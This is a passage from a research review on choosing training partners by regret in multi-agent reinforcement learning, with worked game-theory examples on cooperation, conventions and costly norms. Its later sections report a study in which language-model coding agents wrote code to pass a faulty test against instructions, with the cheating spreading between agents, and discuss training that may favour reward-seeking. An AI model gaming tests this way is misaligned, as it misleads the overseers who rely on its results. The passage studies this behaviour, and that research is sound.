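Computing regret in either the partner's or the group's payoff requires the partner's rewards. These are easy to obtain in simulation, especially when the partner is a frozen copy of the student, which has the same reward function. If the partner is a person or another company's agent, the teacher would have to estimate its rewards.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate others' rewards from what it saw happen to them. In a game about opening a door and another about cleaning a river, these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In a third, about leaving apples to regrow, the agents that saw the true rewards earned a higher total. All the agents in these tests had the same reward function. When the student and partner have different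 tastes, the estimate reflects how much the student would enjoy being in the partner's place, which may be quite different from how much the partner enjoys it.

Another approach infers rewards from behaviour, but a generous partner is easy to misread. A cook who hands over every onion may enjoy the job or may be making a sacrifice. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) show that an observer can identify what each agent wants by watching the same agents in different groups, but generally not by watching one group alone. They also find that when a method fails to separate altruism from personal preferences, optimising an agent for cooperation can make it adversarial.

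#### Comparing payoffs

Group regret also requires the two players' payoffs to be in a common unit. If the partner's payoffs in the dilemma were recorded on a scale ten times smaller, the student would lose 1 point by cooperating and the partner would appear to gain only 0.4, so defection would maximise the sum. Altruistic regret doesn't add the two players' payoffs, but a teacher that ranks partners by it still has to compare one partner's losses with another's. Loftin and colleagues scale all payoffs to between 0 and 1, but this doesn't determine whether one partner's full range matters as much as another's.

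A sum also doesn't reflect how the players divide it. Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) replace the sum with proportional fairness, which adds the logarithms of payoffs and so ranks outcomes by the product of the payoffs. In the one-shot dilemma, this product is higher when a player matches the other's move. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 4 × 4 = 16 and defecting gives 5 × 0 = 0, while against a defector, cooperating gives 0 × 5 = 0 and defecting gives 1 × 1 = 1. Unlike the sum's ranking, this ranking doesn't change if one player's payoffs are rescaled, but it can change if a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 1 makes cooperating with the defector the better choice again, since 1 × 6 = 6 and 2 × 2 = 4.

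#### Partners that defect

The designer also has to decide how much a defecting partner's gains should count. A plain sum of payoffs counts them in full. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) maximises the group's total while capping each agent's regret in its own payoff, which limits how much any agent sacrifices. In the one-shot dilemma, cooperating adds 1 point of this regret whether the partner cooperates or defects, so a cap of 0.2 would let the student cooperate at most 20% of the time, even with a cooperator. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts an agent's altruism to the relationship it infers with each co-player. This is closer to reciprocity, but it requires the student to tell a hostile partner from one that is only retaliating.

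No published work appears to have used altruistic regret, or group regret in a mixed-motive game, to select training partners. *ROTATE* trains partners using cooperative regret, but only in settings where the whole team shares one reward, so the student's, partner's and group's payoffs are the same. Villin and colleagues choose partners by regret in the same dilemma, but they average payoffs only over copies of the student, which leaves out the payoffs of scripted partners.

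Rutherford and colleagues score multi-robot maps by the average of the robots' individual regret estimates. This score selects environments instead of partners, and it differs from group regret. In the one-shot dilemma, when both players cooperate, the average is 1 and group regret is 0. When both defect, the average is 0 and group regret is 3. A teacher using the average would therefore treat mutual cooperation as the problem to correct.

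## Cooperation and norms in populations trained this way

The calculations so far took the partners as given. In MAESTRO the partners are earlier versions of the student, so what the student learns from partners chosen by regret will affect how its later partners behave. This feedback affects conventions differently from norms that lower an agent's own reward when it follows them.

### Conventions and costly norms

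A convention is a pattern that everyone gains by following, such as which side of a corridor to walk on. Nobody has to enforce it, because anyone who picks the wrong side bumps into people. Other norms, such as waiting one's turn, require people to give something up. Someone who breaks such a norm benefits as long as nobody reacts, so it usually depends on punishment, even if that is only a refusal to deal with the offender again.

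Suppose two agents meet ten times in a corridor and each earns 1 point whenever they choose the same side. If every frozen copy keeps left, a student that keeps left has no regret and never meets an agent that keeps right. If one copy keeps right, the student's regret against it is 10, so a regret-maximising teacher selects it. The student can then learn to choose a side at random at the first meeting and match its partner afterwards, which reduces its average regret to 0.5 against either kind of partner. Choosing partners by regret therefore encourages flexibility about conventions, provided the population contains more than one convention.

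Choosing partners by regret does not move a population away from a poor convention. Suppose the right-hand side is wider, so that two agents who both keep right get 2 points each, while two who both keep left get 1. If every copy keeps left, a student that goes right gets nothing. Keeping left therefore causes no regret, although each agent gets half of what it could. A single old copy that keeps right would change this. In a one-off meeting, the student's regret is 2 points if it goes left with that copy and 1 point if it goes right with any other, so the minimax-regret student goes right two thirds of the time.

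### How defection takes over

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a student that cooperates with probability p has a regret of p against every copy. The teacher's choice of opponent makes no difference, because every game pushes the student equally towards defection. Later copies therefore cooperate less, and eventually they all defect. The student then earns 5 points from the oldest, most cooperative copies and 1 from recent ones, with zero regret against all of them. Measured by regret, training is complete, although two current students playing each other earn 1 point each when they could earn 4 each by cooperating.

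Repeating the game doesn't by itself prevent defection. An untrained copy moves at random regardless of what the student does, so the student's best response is to defect in every round. The first trained copy therefore always defects, and the best response to it is also to always defect. A population that starts this way contains no partner against which defecting causes regret.

A single reciprocator changes the calculation. In a game of T rounds, a student that always defects has a regret of 3(T − 1) against a tit-for-tat copy and zero against the defectors. If the student has to choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection, tit-for-tat earns more once the share of its games played against reciprocators exceeds

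1 / [3(T − 1)].

That share is 1/6 for three rounds and 1/27, or about 4%, for ten. If one of 50 copies is a reciprocator, uniform sampling would give it 2% of the games, below the 4% needed in a ten-round game. MAESTRO's rule would give it about 90% once the teacher had found the regret. Selection by regret can therefore spread reciprocity from a single reciprocator, which is an advantage over fictitious self-play.

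The teacher first has to find that regret. A new copy in a population of 50 starts with only 0.2% of the games, and positive value loss would not reveal the regret until the student happened to cooperate. In a three-round game, cooperating once by accident in the first round raises the student's payoff against tit-for-tat from 7 points to 10, but lowers it against a defector from 3 to 2.

The teacher also can't choose a reciprocator that training has never produced. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar limit in a small model of reinforcement learning. A trait that happened to go with high reward became more common, even though the reward did not depend on it. But if none of the available actions displayed the trait, training could not make it more or less common.

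#### Why old copies matter

Suppose training does begin with a tit-for-tat student and the game lasts three rounds. The best response to its frozen copy is to cooperate twice and defect in the last round. A copy of that improved student will also defect in the last round, so the best response to it is to defect from round two. The table gives the student's regret against each copy in this sequence. Each policy listed reciprocates until the round in which it is set to start defecting.

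| Student | Tit-for-tat copy | Copy that defects from round 3 | From round 2 | From round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Defects from round 3** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Defects from round 2** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Defects from round 1** | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the student trains only against its newest copy, it gradually stops cooperating. Each of the first three policies has a regret of 1 against its own copy, and the student removes that regret by defecting one round earlier. The process stops at constant defection, where regret is zero.

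Old copies of the student can preserve some cooperation that self-play would lose. A teacher that keeps every copy would prevent the student from settling on constant defection, which has a regret of 6 against the original tit-for-tat copy. The lowest worst-case regret against these four copies is 1.5. One policy that achieves it always cooperates in the first round and, if the partner also cooperated, cooperates in the second round half the time.

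The unravelling starts from a known last round. If each round is followed by another with probability at least 1/4, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself, and a population of reciprocators has no regret. A population of constant defectors has no regret either, so choosing partners by regret would change neither population.

### A turn-taking norm

Two delivery robots share a lift, and the norm is to take turns. Following the norm pays the student 2 points and breaking it pays 3, but some partners punish a violation, which costs the student 2 points. The student's payoffs are as follows, with its regret in brackets:

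| Student | Partner that never punishes | Partner that punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the norm** | 2 (1) | 2 (0) |
| **Breaks the norm** | 3 (0) | 1 (1) |

A regret-maximising teacher would pair a student that follows the norm with the lenient partner, and the student would learn to break the norm. The teacher would then pair the student with the punisher, and the student would learn to follow the norm again. If the student can't tell the partners apart, the minimax-regret policy is to follow the norm half the time, which gives a regret of 1/2 against either partner. If it can tell them apart, it can reach zero regret by following the norm only with partners that punish.

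When the robots meet repeatedly, the student can find out which kind of partner it has by breaking the norm once. If the partner punishes it, the student loses 1 point and obeys from then on. Otherwise it keeps breaking the norm and loses nothing. A student that never tests has a regret of 10 against a lenient partner over ten meetings. The minimax-regret student tests at the first meeting with probability 10/11 and otherwise always obeys, so it usually ends up following the norm only with partners that enforce it. Testing with this probability keeps its regret to about 0.91 with either partner.

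Partial enforcement may not be enough. If a partner punishes each violation with probability z, breaking the norm gives an average payoff of 3 − 2z, which exceeds the payoff of 2 for following it whenever z is below 1/2. With a partner that punishes 40% of violations, an agent that follows the norm has a regret of 0.2, so a regret-based teacher would count following it as a mistake.

Frozen copies add another problem if punishing a violation lowers the punisher's own score, say by half a point. In a one-off meeting, a student that punishes gets nothing back, so its regret is 0.5 and it learns to let violations pass. Followers that meet lenient copies of this student then learn to break the norm. If the same two agents meet again, the punisher can recover the half point, but only if the offender reacts to the punishment.

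A population in which everyone follows the norm can still lose the agents that enforce it. If nobody breaks the norm, a student that has forgotten how to punish gets the same reward as one that remembers, so choosing partners by regret doesn't correct the lapse. An agent paired with a frozen copy of that student can then get more reward by breaking the norm.

The competence and rationality constraints would not exclude lenient partners, because letting a violation pass can be in a partner's interest. Group regret would favour following the norm with both partners if each violation made the partner lose more than 1 point.

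### When agents choose their own partners

In all these examples, the teacher decides who plays whom, so the student never loses a future partner by breaking a norm. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let the agents choose their partners. In each round, every agent picked another and played a prisoner's dilemma with it once. Two cooperators scored 3 points each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector scored 4 and its partner nothing. The chosen agent could not refuse, and popular agents could play many times. Agents saw only each other's latest move, and each learned to maximise its own reward.

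When the experimenters paired agents at random, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When agents chose their partners, cooperation emerged in stages, averaged over 14 runs:

1. At first, agents chose badly and learned to defect.
2. From about 2,500 episodes, they picked partners that had just cooperated, and mostly defected against them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, exploitation declined as more agents learned to retaliate. By 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game.
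4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy.

The payoffs help explain why selfish agents cooperated. An agent loses 1 point in the current game by cooperating, whatever its partner does. If it cooperates in an extra game with another cooperator, it gains 3 points. Cooperating therefore raises its total score if it brings, on average, more than a third of an extra game of this kind. Under a regret-maximising teacher, a student's record doesn't bring it extra games, so only the lost point counts. Regret could include the benefit of a good reputation if choosing partners were part of the game, because the best response would then take later choices of partner into account.

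During the second stage, agents learned to defect against partners that tolerated it, which is also what a regret-maximising teacher would teach a reciprocating student. Cooperation recovered because the victims were still learning and began to retaliate. A frozen copy can't learn to retaliate, so unless its policy already does so, it stays exploitable for as long as it remains in the population.

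Anastassacos and colleagues also found that punishing defectors made agents less likely to be chosen as partners. Agents saw only one past move, so a tit-for-tat player that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem while benefiting from the punishment that others carried out, and at some stages they earned the most. A longer record of past moves might have let agents distinguish punishment from exploitation.

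The outcome also depended on how often agents tried random actions. When they explored more, the population moved through the stages faster but ended up less cooperative. When they explored too little, they failed to reach cooperation even after twice as many episodes. Partner choice can support cooperation among selfish learners, but this experiment does not show that it does so reliably.

### Varied kitchens with one partner

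When players share a reward, the main obstacle to cooperation is usually that they follow conflicting conventions. Training in varied environments may help, even if the partner never varies. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play on a wide range of randomly generated tasks, then paired them with partners they had not trained with.

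The first experiment used a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they occupy different green squares. On a fixed grid, one self-play pair may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, while another pair learns the reverse. If the red agent from one pair then plays with the blue agent from the other, both head for the same square. Training with many partners can teach an agent to go wherever its partner doesn't, but the agent may fail if the squares move.

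Jha and colleagues instead moved the agents and the green squares at the start of each game. On the fixed grid, which they had kept out of training, separately trained agents scored 0.931 together, compared with 0.955 for a player that responded perfectly to its partner. Arbitrary rules such as "red goes up" stop working when the layout keeps changing. There are probably fewer rules that work on most grids, such as heading for the nearest free square, so separately trained agents are more likely to learn the same one.

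The main test used Overcooked, with a generator that could produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The comparison methods each trained on a single kitchen. Two of them, fictitious co-play and a method called E3T, scored zero on 100 new kitchens, which mostly shows that they had learned one layout. The five standard kitchens are a more informative test, because the comparison methods had trained there and the agents trained on varied kitchens had not. When separately trained agents from each method played together there, those trained on varied kitchens still scored highest. Training them for another 100 million steps on a particular kitchen improved their results there but made them worse on new ones.

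Agents could score highly in this test just because every training run had settled on the same habit, such as walking clockwise. To check for this, Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods and modelled a population in which methods that scored well became more common. The population moved towards agents trained on varied kitchens, with or without the extra practice.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two difficult kitchens. Agents trained on varied kitchens scored higher with people than fictitious co-play did, but lower than E3T, which had trained on the test kitchens. Participants nevertheless rated the agents trained on varied kitchens as more adaptive and less frustrating than the others, and these agents collided with people least often. The researchers suggest that these agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way.

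This norm is closer to a convention than to the turn-taking norm. Both cooks earn the same reward, so an agent that blocks its partner lowers its own score, and nobody has to punish the blocking. The study is good evidence that varied tasks can make agents easier to work with when interests coincide, but it provides little evidence about whether they would keep a norm that lowered their own reward. The generator also drew kitchens at random rather than choosing them by regret.

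The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge (Ruhdorfer et al., 2024) studied unsupervised environment design in Overcooked. According to Jha et al., the agents coordinated poorly with new partners in new kitchens, and the generator could produce kitchens that no team could solve. Exact regret would rule out such kitchens, but estimated regret might not. You et al. screened out impossible kitchens, so these can't explain why MAESTRO did worse than random kitchens in their study.

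### Varied partners in one game

Varied partners can matter more when interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents learned to cooperate only when their partners included scripted ones and they had to work out whom they were playing. The result held over 10 runs for two quite different learning methods, one that learned only from rewards and one that also learned to predict how a game would continue.

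Agents in these experiments came to cooperate by trying to influence partners that adapt during a game. An agent that knows its partner's identity from the start has less reason to adapt to what the partner does, so the partner can influence it less.

A regret-maximising teacher would change the mixture of partners on which this process depends. With the earlier payoffs of 4, 0, 5 and 1, the regrets over 100 rounds against three partners that the scripted pool could contain are:

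| Student | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Reversed tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100 | 1 | 496 |
| Always defects | 0 | 297 | 0 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 100 | 1 | 250 |

Reversed tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then does the opposite of the student's last move, so it rewards defection and punishes cooperation. Of these three partners, it causes by far the most regret for both cooperative students. The teacher would therefore pair those students mostly with a partner that few people would want an agent to prepare for. A student that always defects would mostly meet tit-for-tat instead.

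If the student learned to recognise both partners quickly, its regret would fall and the teacher would move on to others. But a rule like MAESTRO's, which gives at least 90% of games to one partner at a time, might never give the student enough variety to learn this. Reserving a fixed share of games for randomly drawn partners, as Weis and colleagues did, might prevent the problem, though they didn't test it with a rule like MAESTRO's.

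### Rule-breaking that spreads without training

The student picks up a habit from frozen copies because it trains with them. Among language models, a rule violation can also spread when one agent just sees another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade writing code only to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

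When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission had an "accepted" label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

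Part of this fits the turn-taking example, in which agents obey the rule only where someone enforces it. Of 68 single agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated without any example to copy. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat.

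Many agents cheated even when the cheats they saw had been rejected. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, went on to cheat, perhaps because rejection wasn't much of a punishment. Where the tests alone decided the label, correct code failed too, so a rejected cheat did no worse than honest work. Vaid also suggests that agents learned a working method from the record, as well as taking it as permission to cheat.

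Warnings from honest teammates worked better, especially when they came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one warning and 2 when there were two.

Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. In the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. But in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Models also differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

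Vaid did not train any of these models, so the experiments do not test selection by regret. But the combination could cause trouble. Suppose a teacher scores a solution to a coding problem 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. On a problem with a faulty test, an honest student scores 0 and a cheat scores 1, so the honest student's regret is 1. On a sound problem that it already solves, its regret is 0. The teacher would therefore favour faulty problems, and training on them would reward cheating. A penalty of more than 1 for cheating would reverse this, but only if the scoring system detected the cheating.

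### Strategies that varied training might favour

A teacher that keeps changing partners and environments may also affect which general strategies the student learns. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model of two ways an AI can earn reward in training. The AI can learn a separate skill for each environment, or it can reason about what the grader will reward and act on that. In the model, the second approach can win if it earns more reward at first or improves faster with practice. Practice in one environment also helps in similar ones, so adding environments can favour whichever approach carries over better.

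This leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even a habit that is very rare at the start can come to dominate if the training is varied enough, and the rarer the habit, the more variety it needs. The result depends on strong assumptions, such as that getting better at a task directly does nothing to improve the reward-seeking approach to it. The model trains on all environments at once, though training on a series of increasingly difficult ones reportedly seems to give similar results.

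*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to study such questions with data. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups, but not on a curriculum that chooses partners or environments by regret.

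The turn-taking example suggests measuring whether students in such a curriculum learn to test norms. A student that meets many different norms could learn each one separately, or it could learn to break a rule once and see whether anyone reacts. Testing works for any norm with mild, immediate punishment, so it might carry over to new partners better than obedience to a particular rule. Unforgiving partners, such as grim-trigger players, would discourage testing.
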